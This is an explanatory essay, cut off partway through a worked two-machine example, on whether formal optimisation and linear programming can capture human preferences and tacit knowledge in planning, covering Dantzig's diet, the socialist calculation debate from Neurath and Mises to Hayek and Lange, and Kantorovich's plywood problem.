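# Whether formal optimisation can capture human preferences and tacit knowledge in planning

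## What an optimiser must be given

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best of many possible choices, where "best" means giving some formula its largest or smallest value. Planners use it to schedule machines, route buses and share out supplies, and in the mid-twentieth century some Soviet mathematicians hoped to steer a national economy with it. Critics of central planning have argued for about a hundred years that such attempts must fail, mainly because people's wants do not fit into a formula and much of what workers, managers and customers know never reaches a planner as data. The argument began with whole economies, but a school district or a food bank that plans by formula also needs a goal and data.

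A textbook example, *Optimized Diet*, is small enough to set out in full. Inspectors have told a snack bar that its dishes lack vitamins and fibre. The owner decides to add raw carrot at €0.75 a kilogram, white cabbage at €0.50, and pickled cucumber from a stock in the cellar, which he values at only €0.15 because he will probably never sell it. He wants the cheapest side dish that satisfies the inspectors. With each vegetable in kilograms, his problem is to minimise

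0.75 × carrot + 0.5 × cabbage + 0.15 × cucumber

while using no negative amounts and meeting these requirements:

- vitamin A (mg): 35 × carrot + 0.5 × cabbage + 0.5 × cucumber ≥ 0.5
- vitamin C (mg): 60 × carrot + 300 × cabbage + 10 × cucumber ≥ 15
- fibre (g): 30 × carrot + 20 × cabbage + 10 × cucumber ≥ 4

The cost formula is the objective function, which an optimiser maximises or, as here, minimises. Each requirement is a constraint, a limit that any acceptable plan must satisfy. The optimiser also needs the numbers 35, 60, 30 and so on, which are easy to overlook because they sit inside the constraints. They relate inputs to outputs. Here they give the nutrients in a kilogram of vegetable; in a factory they would give the steel and machine time that go into one part. Since the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums, the owner's problem is a linear programme.

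The cheapest dish contains 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber, and costs about seven cents. The same calculation yields shadow prices, which show how much the best attainable value would rise if one more unit of a scarce resource were available. When the constraint is a requirement, as it is here, the shadow price is the added cost of requiring one more unit. On these figures, requiring another gram of fibre would add about 1.4 cents to the cost of each dish.

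The result meets every requirement the owner wrote down, but nobody would want to eat it. It is mostly pickle because he didn't write down a limit on pickle.

George Dantzig, the American mathematician who invented the simplex method for solving such problems, had the same trouble when he planned his own diet. As he recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990), his doctor told him in the early 1950s to lose weight, and he decided to compute his meals from data on more than 500 foods, with a ceiling of 1,500 calories a day. He wanted to feel full, but no food table lists fullness, so he maximised the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. This was a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a planner optimises in place of what he wants. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his source gave the water content of vinegar as zero. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included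 200 bouillon cubes a day. Four of them in a cup of hot water turned out to be undrinkable brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day and got two pounds of bran instead; he capped the bran and got two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne, who had been studying the menus, then took the ideas she liked from them and put him on a diet she devised, on which he lost 22 pounds.

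Dantzig told this story for laughs some forty years later, and *Optimized Diet* says only that its truth is "not entirely out of the question", so it is just an illustration. But the vinegar came from a bad proxy and a wrong datum, and the salt from a limit that everybody knew but nobody had written down. Both kinds of problem also occur in larger-scale planning.

### What a planned economy would require

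The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew up a list of what Soviet planners would have needed in order to plan in the manner of Leonid Kantorovich, the mathematician who worked out linear programming in 1939. It appears in Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on a novel about Soviet planning:

- an objective function that covers every good and service in the economy;
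- complete and accurate knowledge of the available resources and other physical limits;
- equally complete knowledge of productive capacities, that is, of the ways to convert inputs into outputs;
- linearity in all of these;
- an immense amount of computing time.

An optimiser needs an objective function that sets the relative value of every good, such as how many towels are worth one coat. Most organisations avoid this problem. Shalizi remarks in his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021) that a firm can maximise profit and a non-profit body with a clear mission can minimise cost. A whole economy has no such ready-made objective, because its "profit" would consist of claims on its own products, at prices the planners themselves had set. Kantorovich used a given assortment instead. He fixed the proportions of the goods in advance (three nappies to every towel, say) and maximised the number of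 complete sets. But someone still has to choose the proportions, which is the same decision in another form. Whoever makes it, the formula will reflect planners' preferences, the priorities of those who draw up the plan, and these may differ from the priorities of the people it serves. Profit is not neutral either. It reflects only effective demand, meaning wants backed by money, so a rich customer's passing wish can count for more than a poor customer's need for food.

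The planner's data must divide goods into categories narrow enough that any item in a category can replace any other. Even "apples" may be too broad. Dantzig paraphrases the economist George Stigler, who worked on the cheapest adequate diet during the Second World War, as saying that 100 grams of apple may contain anything from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C, depending on the variety. Shalizi considers random errors in such figures tolerable, because some methods do well on average as long as the errors do not lean one way. But he knows of no good mathematical remedy if managers lie about what their plants can do.

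Linearity means that the ten-thousandth towel takes as much cotton and labour as the first. Fixed costs violate this assumption. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a minimum cost however little the plane carries. When a problem includes such costs, no general-purpose method reliably finds the best plan in a reasonable time.

People often confuse doubts about computing time with two other doubts, that nobody can write down what people want as an objective function and that nobody can gather the data on an economy's resources and techniques in one place. Even a planner who had both might not be able to compute a plan in time. On the best guarantees that Shalizi knew of, the time needed for *n* variables grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes some 30 billion times as long. He supposed that a computer could handle 12 million variables,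 one for each distinct product counted in the USSR in 1983, in one second. Distinguishing the products by a thousand locations would then increase the time for one plan to about a thousand years. The estimate is based on the computers and algorithms of 2012. In a sequel, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he called the difficulty one of scale, not principle. He said this kind of planning works with good data, an unambiguous objective and a small enough problem, and that the size of problem that counts as small enough grows as computers improve.

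Faster computers do not resolve the other two doubts. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made the same distinction long before, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that if the planner has all the information, a system of preferences and full knowledge of the means, the remaining problem is "purely one of logic", and he denied that this was the problem a society faces. Speed was not the difficulty in Dantzig's case either, since his computer finished in time for supper. The doubts are connected, however, because a planner who answers complaints about coarse data by splitting goods more finely, such as by listing coats in Smolensk separately from coats in Moscow, adds variables and so lengthens the computation.

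### Four senses of "capturing" a preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee. The preference she states, the one her choices show and the one she holds on reflection may differ. Her ranking can also depend on her purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. A preference function is a formula that gives higher numbers to the outcomes a person or organisation prefers. The claim that a formula captures people's preferences can mean at least four things.

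It may mean only that such a function exists. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, contains the theorem that, for a finite list of options, a function exists if and only if the person's ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if the person can compare any two options, if only to call them equal. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as.

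Real rankings can fail on both counts. A person may have no answer to whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. She may also be unable to taste the difference between coffee with no sugar and coffee with one grain, or between one grain and two, and so on up to 999, yet much prefer the first cup to the last. There is another exception when quantities vary continuously. If one good has absolute priority, so that no amount of another can make up for losing any of it, no ordinary preference function fits. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this, and the Encyclopedia's *Notes to Preferences* describe the result. Even when a preference function exists, a linear programme also needs constant weights, and people rarely value a tenth coat as much as the first.

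Preferences must also be elicited, through questions, bids or observed choices. Observed choices can mislead. A polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there is also an orange, and no fixed ranking of "apple" against "nothing" fits both choices. Answers to questions can mislead too. According to the Encyclopedia, some researchers believe that people construct an overall preference when they are asked for it, and that the wording of the question influences the result. There are also a great many questions to answer, and Shalizi thinks that any one human planner who had to give a weight to every good in an economy would make most of the weights up.

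Even if elicitation succeeds for each person separately, a plan for many people still needs one objective. Suppose three neighbours rank a park, a pool and a library. Ada's order is park, pool, library; Ben's is pool, library, park; Cleo's is library, park, pool. Two of the three prefer the park to the pool, two prefer the pool to the library, and two prefer the library to the park. The majority's ranking runs in a circle, so no preference function can represent it, even though each neighbour has one. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the circle by converting everything into money and adding it up, but people dispute the conversion rates. Voting on plans is also difficult in practice, because citizens can vote only on a summary and officials have to fill in the details. In Shalizi's view, the details call for value judgements just as much as the summary did.

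Finally, a formula that fits people's preferences this year may not fit them next year, because people find out that they dislike what they asked for, and their tastes change with age and habit. Stigler and his fellow economist Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes of taste are changes in prices and information, with stable preferences underneath. Even if they were right, a planner's formula that puts weights on goods would become outdated whenever people learned something new about the goods. This is why Shalizi, a critic of unregulated markets, wants some systematic feedback from users to producers about what sells and what does not.

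### Scattered knowledge and knowledge that resists stating

Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of particular circumstances that is split among many people, none of whom has all of it. When ten friends want to have dinner together, each knows their own free evenings and nobody knows everyone's, but a round of messages will collect them. Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge. His examples include machines that stand partly idle and cargo ships that sail half empty. The people concerned could put any of these facts into words, but there are very many such facts, they go out of date quickly, and statistics lump together items whose differences matter to the decision.

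Tacit knowledge is knowledge shown in practice that its holder cannot fully state. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the usual example is riding a bicycle, which the sociologist Harry Collins discusses in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. A round of messages cannot collect this knowledge, because even a willing rider cannot describe the skill adequately. In *Information, the Tip of the Tacit Iceberg* (2005), the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell stresses the difference between tacit knowledge and knowledge that can be communicated, and concludes that no mechanism can elicit tacit knowledge. This follows from his definition of tacit knowledge as not directly communicable, but the definition does not establish how much knowledge is tacit.

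If Collins is right in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, more tacit knowledge can be made explicit than one might think. Some knowledge stays tacit only because its holder is keeping it secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. The salt limit that Dantzig's doctor had never thought to mention is a good example. Collins thinks bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle can also be explained in principle. But he sees no way, "as far as we can foresee", to make explicit the knowledge that people have from living in a society, such as a sense of what others will accept.

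Planners can deal with tacit knowledge in four ways. They can get someone to state it, which turns it into an ordinary constraint, as Dantzig did once the brine had prompted the question. They can arrange for one person to pass it on to another. The scientists in Collins's first study, who were learning to build a new kind of laser, needed contact with people who already knew how. The learner gains the skill, but the planner's data don't change. Planners can also build a machine that imitates the performance, whether or not anyone has put the skill into words. Collins held that machines could take over much of a master baker's work, though not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. Or they can leave the decision to whoever holds the knowledge, as happened when Anne Dantzig took charge of the menus, and as Hayek advised when he wrote of the "man on the spot". The planner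 then stops optimising that part of the problem, and has to work out what the person on the spot needs to know about the rest.

These are easy to confuse. A machine's ability to imitate a skill does not show that anyone has stated the skill, and people may still be able to teach a skill that nobody can state.

People have tried to plan by formula, or to work around the lack of one, in settings ranging from a Soviet plywood trust in 1939 to call-centre software in the 2020s. For each attempt, one can ask what the planners optimised, who supplied the goal, who supplied the data, and what the planners left out. It is harder to determine whether a better formula or a better question to the people concerned would have supplied what was missing, or whether only a different institution could have done so.

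## Can a planner obtain the data? The debate from Mises to Hayek

The socialist calculation debate, over whether planners could obtain the data they needed, began in Vienna just after the First World War. Otto Neurath, a philosopher and economist who had run a central planning office in revolutionary Munich, thought the war had shown that a state could plan production and that money would become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises, an economist at the Vienna chamber of commerce, answered in 1920 that planners in such a state would have no way to work out what anything cost. The Polish economist Oskar Lange and Hayek joined the debate in the 1930s and 1940s, and it continues among economists today.

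### Neurath: comparing plans in kind

Neurath judged an economy by how people lived in it, including their housing, food, health, working hours and leisure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, he objected both to Marx's labour theory of value and to the Viennese economists' commitment to maximising utility. He wanted planners to calculate in kind, using physical quantities such as tonnes of coal and hours of work. *Article on Neurath*, a page on a socialist website, quotes a 1925 passage in which he describes society as a single economic agent that "organises production without using a unit of account".

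One of Neurath's examples, from *Personal Life and Class Struggle* (1928), concerns coal. Planners can save coal by making people work harder, or spare the workers by burning more coal. If they expect water power or solar heat to replace coal, they can burn it freely. If they fear that a later generation will freeze, they may prefer to save it. Engineers can work out how much coal and labour each plan would use, but they cannot calculate how many extra hours of work today are worth one person's warmth in fifty years, because the two have no common unit. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable. Neurath concluded that nobody could reduce whole plans to totals and pick the largest, so people would have to compare the plans in physical terms and use their judgement.

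Neurath strongly supported planning but did not believe in a single objective function. His method works well when there are only a few plans to compare. People can reject a plan that gives less of everything than another without using a common unit, and they can argue about the rest. But ten factories with four production methods each allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million plans. Most of these will use less of one input and more of another, so few are worse in every respect. Somebody has to produce a shortlist, which is hard without some way to compare a tonne of steel with a day's work. In a related criticism, Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, finds Neurath's answer to Mises unsatisfactory because Neurath saw no need to look for non-market techniques that would make goods comparable to some degree.

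### Mises: no market for machines, no prices for them

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises conceded that socialist planners could learn what consumers want. He imagined a socialist state that gives everyone coupons for consumer goods. People would trade what they received, so beer drinkers would swap their soft drinks for more beer, and they could still use money for these exchanges. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials who counted a cigar as three cigarettes would short-change everyone who was given cigarettes. Officials could watch these exchange rates and produce more of the goods people wanted more. Mises was even willing to suppose that the officials knew exactly which goods people needed most urgently.

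His difficulty was with production goods, meaning machines, raw materials and half-finished products. In a socialist state these belong to the community, so nobody buys or sells them. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, set out his argument in three steps:

1. Without private property in the means of production, there is no market for them.
2. Without a market for them, they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are.
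3. Without such prices, nobody can calculate which of the technically possible ways to produce something is worth its cost.

Mises's example is a new railway. The planners know that the line would save resources on some transport, and that building and maintaining it would use iron, coal, labour and machines. They can list the savings and the resources used, but in physical terms they cannot subtract one list from the other. They could still decide to build the line, but only based on "vague estimates".

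Some Marxists proposed hours of labour as the common unit. Mises replied with an example in which product P takes 8 hours of labour and two units of a raw material, while product Q takes 9 hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes one hour to extract, so both products embody 10 hours of labour and count as equal. If an hour of labour costs 1 and a unit of the material costs *p*, P costs 8 + 2*p* and Q costs 9 + *p*, which are equal only if *p* = 1. If the material is scarce and *p* is 3, P costs 14 and Q costs 12. Planners who counted only hours would use up the scarce material too fast. Mises added that an hour of skilled work differs from an hour of simple work, and that the wage rates used to convert one into the other come from a market.

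Mises did not think money measured everything. The accounts of a proposed waterworks leave out the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except perhaps through lost tourism. Mises saw no great harm in this, because people value beauty directly and can weigh it against the money. He and Neurath therefore agreed that the last step in such a decision is a judgement, but they disagreed about the long chain of intermediate goods that comes before it. Mises thought unaided judgement would fail there because there are too many possibilities.

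The third step is open to an objection that Mises nearly made himself. He allowed that officials might value a means of production by working out which needs would go unmet without it, which is essentially a shadow price. He thought they could not express such values in a single unit, but a linear programme expresses all its shadow prices in the unit of its objective. Anyone who has the objective and the data can therefore calculate scarcity values without a market. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already argued in 1908 that the equations of a planned economy had a solution in principle, although he thought them impossible to solve in practice. Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, accepts Mises's conclusion but calls his focus on a common unit a mistake, since an algorithm can work out, without converting everything into one measure, which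 sets of goods a given stock of resources will produce.

A defender of Mises can answer that a planner still needs a source for the objective and the data. The snack-bar owner's shadow prices were in euros because he took the prices of carrot and cabbage from a market. Mises admitted that planners could manage in an economy where nothing changed, by repeating the last arrangements of the market economy. He thought this was conceivable but not possible in practice, because conditions always change and because socialism would itself change what people bought by levelling their incomes. Hayek later made this problem of keeping data up to date the centre of the case against planning.

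### Lange: a board that sets prices

Lange accepted that planners need prices for production goods, but in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) he denied that only a market can supply them. He argued that Mises had confused two meanings of "price": the rate at which people exchange goods in a market and, more generally, the terms on which one alternative is available instead of another. A planning board can announce prices in the second sense.

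Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay describes Lange's scheme. People spend their incomes freely on consumer goods, while a Central Planning Board sets a price for every input. The managers of state enterprises treat these prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production, and set output at the level where the cost of one more unit equals its price. The Board then corrects its prices by trial and error, raising them when demand exceeds supply and lowering them when goods pile up. It does not need to know why people want more of something. Lange thought that incomes would be more equal than in a real market, because nobody would live off capital, and that investment would depend less on short-term swings of opinion.

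Lange's scheme has no objective function for the whole economy. Consumers determine most of what is produced through their spending, so the scheme still counts only effective demand, though incomes are less unequal. Planners choose the public goods according to their own preferences. Many economists found the scheme convincing. Robert Heilbroner, an American economist whom Boettke and colleagues quote, recalled in 1990 that fifty years earlier people had felt Lange had "decisively won the argument".

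Hayek disagreed in *Socialist Calculation: The Competitive "Solution"* (1940). He asked what would make managers look for the lowest cost, and how the Board would know if they had not. To check, inspectors would have to work out what production would have cost under methods that nobody had tried. He also doubted that the Board could adjust prices as often or as finely as traders do. It would have to set them for broad categories of goods, even though a part in stock near the factory is worth more than the same part a week's journey away. Large machines built to order have no warehouse stock for the Board to watch.

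In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange said that if he were writing his earlier essay now, he would tell Hayek to put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He admitted that some problems would be too large for any computer, a serious qualification because the time needed rises steeply with the number of products. He thought that computer planning of long-term investment could fulfil "a function which the market never was able to perform" (quoted in Megger).

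The proposals in the two essays require very different data. Under the 1936 scheme, the Board needs to know little more than which stocks are rising and which are falling, because the managers handle the technical details. A computer that solves the equations directly needs every coefficient in them. Lange's later proposal is therefore faster in theory but much more vulnerable to Hayek's objection.

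### Hayek: facts that nobody has collected

Hayek asked how anyone comes to know the data. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), he pointed out that when economists describe an economy in equilibrium, they mean that everyone's plans fit together. Logic can show what people would do if they had the right knowledge, but not how they would get it, which is a factual question about how people learn.

Hayek turned this into an argument about planning in his 1945 essay. Like Lange, he thought that even a single planner with all the data would need to give each scarce resource a number showing its importance. But the facts such a planner would need are scattered and keep changing, and Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". These changes are hard to see in national statistics because totals are steadier than their parts. He thought the totals stay steady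 only because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Even a highly mechanised plant constantly needs things its managers cannot make or foresee, from roof tiles to stationery.

Hayek uses the example of tin to show how the man on the spot learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. Either a source of tin has disappeared or someone has found a new use for it, and users of tin don't need to know which.

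In an invented example, three firms each use one tonne of tin a month, at £250 a tonne. A solder maker would pay up to £500 a tonne, a bronze founder up to £400, and a canner up to £300, above which he would switch to glass jars. When a mine closes, the monthly supply falls from three tonnes to two, and the firms bid against each other until the price passes £300 and the canner switches to glass. His demand raises the price of glass, so a brewer who uses glass bottles sells more beer in barrels. The canner and the brewer both adjust to the tin shortage without needing to know that the mine closed.

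Now suppose that the mine stays open and a fourth firm appears with a new use for tin, which makes a tonne worth £450 to that firm. Four firms now compete for three tonnes. The price again rises past £300, and the canner again drops out. He does the same thing whichever cause raised the price. A planner who knew what tin was worth to every firm, and who wanted to maximise the total in pounds, would also have taken the tin from the canner. But the planner would have needed figures that each firm keeps to itself and may never have written down.

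Lange's Board would get the same result. After the mine closed, stocks of tin would run down at £250, the Board would raise the price until the shortage ended, and the canner would switch to glass. The Board would not need to know about the mine either. The tin example is therefore a good argument for using prices and against a planner who collects all the data, but it does not settle the dispute between Hayek and Lange. That depends on whether a board can adjust millions of prices quickly enough, and on whether managers would report and act honestly. In a polemical foreword to the 1990 edition, the economist Yuri Maltsev wrote that the Soviet government set 22 million prices.

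Hayek's later lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968) contains a stronger argument against Lange. The canner may have learned his figure of £300 only because tin became expensive and he had to experiment with jars, or because a rival who already used them was taking his customers. Hayek compared competition to a sporting contest, which would be pointless if everyone knew beforehand who would win. On this view, some of the planner's missing data do not exist yet, so no questionnaire could collect them. Hayek accepted the awkward consequence that where competition is most useful, nobody can test directly how well it works, because nobody knows which facts it has failed to uncover.

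### Does scattered knowledge require prices?

Hayek argues that because knowledge is scattered, the people who have it should make the decisions. He also argues that prices should coordinate these people, since their decisions have to fit with everyone else's. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second.

In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most economic activity takes place inside organisations, where people follow instructions, budgets and routines and seldom consult a price. Most of these people are employees, not owners, and Simon thought that loyalty to the organisation explained much of their effort. This counts against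 Mises's claim that state managers would lack the motives of private ones.

Mises partly answered this. He wrote that the branches of a large firm can keep separate accounts only because the firm buys and sells in outside markets, which supply the prices it uses internally. The same answer applies to the present-day socialists who, as Megger reports, cite Walmart as proof that planning works on a large scale. Walmart plans its own logistics, but it buys its goods at market prices. Still, Simon's point weakens the general inference, because if only independent owners responding to prices could use local knowledge, large firms ought to be much rarer than they are. Their managers delegate decisions and then coordinate them with orders, stock reports, meetings and telephone calls.

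Prices also leave out information that people need. Hayek claimed that the cause of the shortage does not matter. This is true for a canner deciding how much tin to use this week, but one deciding whether to buy machinery for glass jars needs to know whether a strike has closed the mine for a month or the ore has run out. He would also like to know whether every other canner is about to buy the same machinery. The philosopher John O'Neill made a similar objection in *The Market* (1998). He argued that producers need to know each other's plans to coordinate them, but competition gives them a reason to keep their plans secret. When a price rises, many of them may expand at once and produce too much. Futures markets, in which people trade goods for later delivery, provide some of the missing information, but they exist for relatively few goods.

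O'Neill has also studied the exchange between Hayek and Neurath. Hayek thought calculation in kind rested on a rationalist illusion about how much anyone can know. O'Neill (2004), in *Ecological economics and the politics of knowledge*, describes unpublished notes and letters in which Neurath replied that he shared many of Hayek's premises. This is plausible, since Neurath's case for judgement also starts from the limits of calculation. O'Neill's second article on the exchange, *Knowledge, Planning, and Markets* (2006), examines what non-market organisations can do to coordinate limited knowledge. Scientists, for instance, build on one another's results without buying them. Mises's arguments reached English-speaking readers long before Neurath's, and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, an advocate of planning, suggested in *Otto Neurath and calculation in kind* (2008) that the lack of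 an English translation of Neurath may have made Mises more persuasive.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz doubts that prices can carry as much information as Hayek's admirers suppose. He and Sanford Grossman explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose it costs money to find out how much tin a mine will yield. If the market price already reflected everything the best-informed traders knew, anyone could learn about the yield for nothing by looking at the price, and nobody would pay for the research. But then the price would have no research to reflect. Prices can therefore be only partly informative if information is costly. In *Whither Socialism?* (1994) Stiglitz used a related argument against both sides of the debate. Lange had borrowed the textbook model of a market, in which prices do all the coordinating. Stiglitz argued that if this model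 were accurate, market socialism would have had a good chance of working. But in real economies buyers cannot always see quality and employers cannot always see effort, so firms depend on reputation, contracts and supervision as well as prices.

In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept Hayek's picture of the economy as a system that processes scattered information, but they do not think it supports his policy of leaving markets largely alone. In financial markets, for example, traders often try to guess what other traders will pay, and prices can then drift far from anything people know about the asset. Hodgson (2014) similarly holds that the Austrian stress on knowledge is right, and that it suggests both a continuing need for property and markets and some limits to them.

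These objections weaken the second half of Hayek's inference more than the first. People with short-lived local knowledge often have to act on it themselves, because the opportunity is gone by the time they have reported it. But it does not follow that they must own what they manage, or that a market price is the only signal that can guide them. Hayek was cautious on this point, writing that nobody had "yet succeeded in designing an alternative system" that kept valued features of the existing one, in particular people's freedom to choose their work and use their own knowledge. That is a claim about the alternatives known in 1945, and a new proposal could prove it wrong.

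### Recent versions of the argument

After the collapse of communism in eastern Europe, many economists decided that Mises and Hayek had won the debate. Heilbroner wrote in 1990 that "Mises was right". The agreement did not last, partly because of the financial crisis of 2008 and partly because of faster computers. The economist Duncan Foley, for example, argued in 2020 that Mises had thought the problem was too large to solve, and that soon afterwards Alan Turing and others laid the foundations for machines that could solve it.

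Boettke and colleagues reply that this misunderstands the problem. A planner must distinguish projects that are technically possible from those that are worth their cost, and they hold that only prices formed by rival bidders supply the knowledge to do so. They conclude that the calculation problem remains insoluble despite artificial intelligence. Their example is a railway with platinum rails, which might be technically superior but would be absurdly wasteful. The example is weaker than the argument, because a linear programme that included the stock of platinum and its other uses would also rule out platinum rails, given the metal's very high shadow price. Boettke and colleagues also need Hayek's argument of 1968, which in this case is that nobody would know all the uses of platinum, or the alternatives to it, unless people had been competing to find them.

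Tegan Truitt, one of the three, restated the Austrian position in *The Calculation Debate in a New Century* (Truitt and Busk 2026), a published conversation with the socialist philosopher Larry Busk. The conversation defines economic calculation as the ability to determine beforehand whether a project's benefits should exceed its costs, and afterwards whether they did. In practice this means profit and loss. It requires that people be able to sell their rights in capital; the other features usually associated with private property matter less. This condition is narrower than "no socialism", since worker-owned firms that could sell their machines to each other would seem to satisfy it. Mises had said much the same when he remarked that a coal syndicate and an iron syndicate could form prices if each owned its equipment, an arrangement he called "workers' capitalism".

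The definition also raises the waterfall problem again. If "costs" means the costs in a firm's accounts, a power station can pass the test while its emissions harm people who never trade with it. For this reason, climate change now comes up regularly in the debate. It features in the conversation with Busk, and *Confronting Mises in a Warming World* (2025) rereads the whole controversy in light of it. A government can tax carbon to give firms a price to calculate with, but officials must first decide what harm to future people is worth in today's money, much as Neurath's planners had to decide about coal.

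Megger goes further than the others and argues that the economic problem is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it. He gives two reasons. First, people cannot fully state what they know and want, so the data can never be complete. Second, human judgement may not follow an algorithm, a view he takes from the physicist Roger Penrose, in which case the economy that results from it would not follow one either. He also cites the economist James Buchanan, who held that individuals have no well-defined objectives apart from the choices they make. If Buchanan is right, a planner cannot learn people's objectives before they choose, because those objectives are not yet well defined.

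The first reason is the better one, though it shows only that a plan will be incomplete, not that it will be worse than the alternatives. Penrose's view of the mind is highly contested, and Megger does not need it. Even if he is right about unpredictable judgement, managers of private firms also face it and still use algorithms to plan production. His reply to those who hope to predict demand from online data is more practical. He grants that such predictions may often be accurate, but says that they cannot anticipate real novelties and give nobody a reason to act on them. Supporters of planning have proposed systems that correct themselves as consumers respond, which would meet part of this objection.

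In *AI and Economic Calculation*, an essay on the site Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes computation, the processing of data, from calculation, the use of relative prices to judge what one gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. She describes knowledge as perception, interpretation and judgement, and says that data appear only when people act on their knowledge in an economy with prices. The canner's sales figures are data, but his sense that customers would put up with glass jars is knowledge, and it may never show up in the figures if he has no occasion to try the jars. A computer can process the figures, but someone has to specify which outcomes matter.

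Because Kiesling defines calculation in terms of prices, a planner without prices cannot calculate, by definition. Her factual claim is that data are a poor substitute for the knowledge behind them, and how poor surely varies. Records of electricity use probably contain most of what an operator needs to meet tomorrow's demand, whereas past sales of tins reveal little about demand for jars that nobody has yet offered. Kiesling says she has no strong theory of where the line between market and state should fall. She also does not rule out putting preferences into an algorithm, provided that people remain involved in distilling them, which she calls a challenging problem in its own right.

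## The plywood problem: linear programming in one factory

Kantorovich came to economics through a question about plywood. He was a young professor of mathematics in Leningrad when engineers from the laboratory of the Plywood Trust, a Soviet state enterprise, asked him how to divide work among the machines that peel wood into thin sheets. Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990) dates the request to 1937. Kantorovich presented his answer in a lecture in May 1939, and the university published an enlarged version that year. It appeared in English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960).

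### Eight machines and five kinds of wood

The trust had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. The peeled wood had to consist of 10 per cent wood 1, 12 per cent wood 2, 28 per cent wood 3, 36 per cent wood 4 and 14 per cent wood 5. The engineers wanted as much of this mixture as possible. The table shows how much each machine could peel in a whole working day spent on one kind of wood, and the plan that Kantorovich's colleague A. I. Iudin calculated by the new method.

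| Machine | Wood 1 | Wood 2 | Wood 3 | Wood 4 | Wood 5 | Plan for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 33% wood 2, 67% wood 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.7 | 17.5 | 91% wood 2, 9% wood 3 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 57% wood 1, 43% wood 3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 94% wood 3, 6% wood 4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 16.0 | all wood 3 |
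| 6 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 15.0 | all wood 4 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 17.0 | all wood 4 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 18.0 | all wood 1 |

The simplest plan would have every machine peel all five woods in the required proportions. At these rates, it would yield about 75.1 units a day. Iudin's plan yields about 78.7, a gain of 5 per cent with no new equipment. The gain comes from differences in the machines' relative speeds on each wood. Machine 6 is slower than machine 8 on every wood, but it is 40 per cent slower on wood 1 and only 9 per cent slower on wood 4, so the plan has it peel wood 4 all day and assigns wood 1 to machine 8. The trust's machines were much alike, which kept the gain small. In an invented example with lathes and milling machines that differ more, Kantorovich raised output from 77 complete sets of parts to 86.

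The 5 per cent is a calculated figure. Kantorovich had only recently sent the solution to the laboratory, and he reports no trial of it on the machines. He also compared the solution with the simplest plan rather than with what the trust's foremen were doing, which may have been better.

There are 40 pairings of a machine with a wood, and there is always a best plan that uses at most 12 of them (8 machines plus 5 woods, minus 1). The engineers needed a mathematician because the standard method was to solve the equations for each possible choice of 12 and compare the results. Kantorovich put the number of trials for the plywood problem at around a billion. He instead looked for five numbers, one for each wood, which he called resolving multipliers and economists now call shadow prices.

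### The method on two machines

An invented workshop with two machines is small enough to work through by hand. In an hour, machine 1 can make 6 of part X or 6 of part Y, and machine 2 can make 2 of X or 4 of Y. Either machine can divide its hour between the parts. A finished set needs one X and one Y. If each machine splits its time equally, the workshop makes 3 + 1 = 4 X and 3 + 2 = 5 Y, which is enough for 4 sets with one Y left over.

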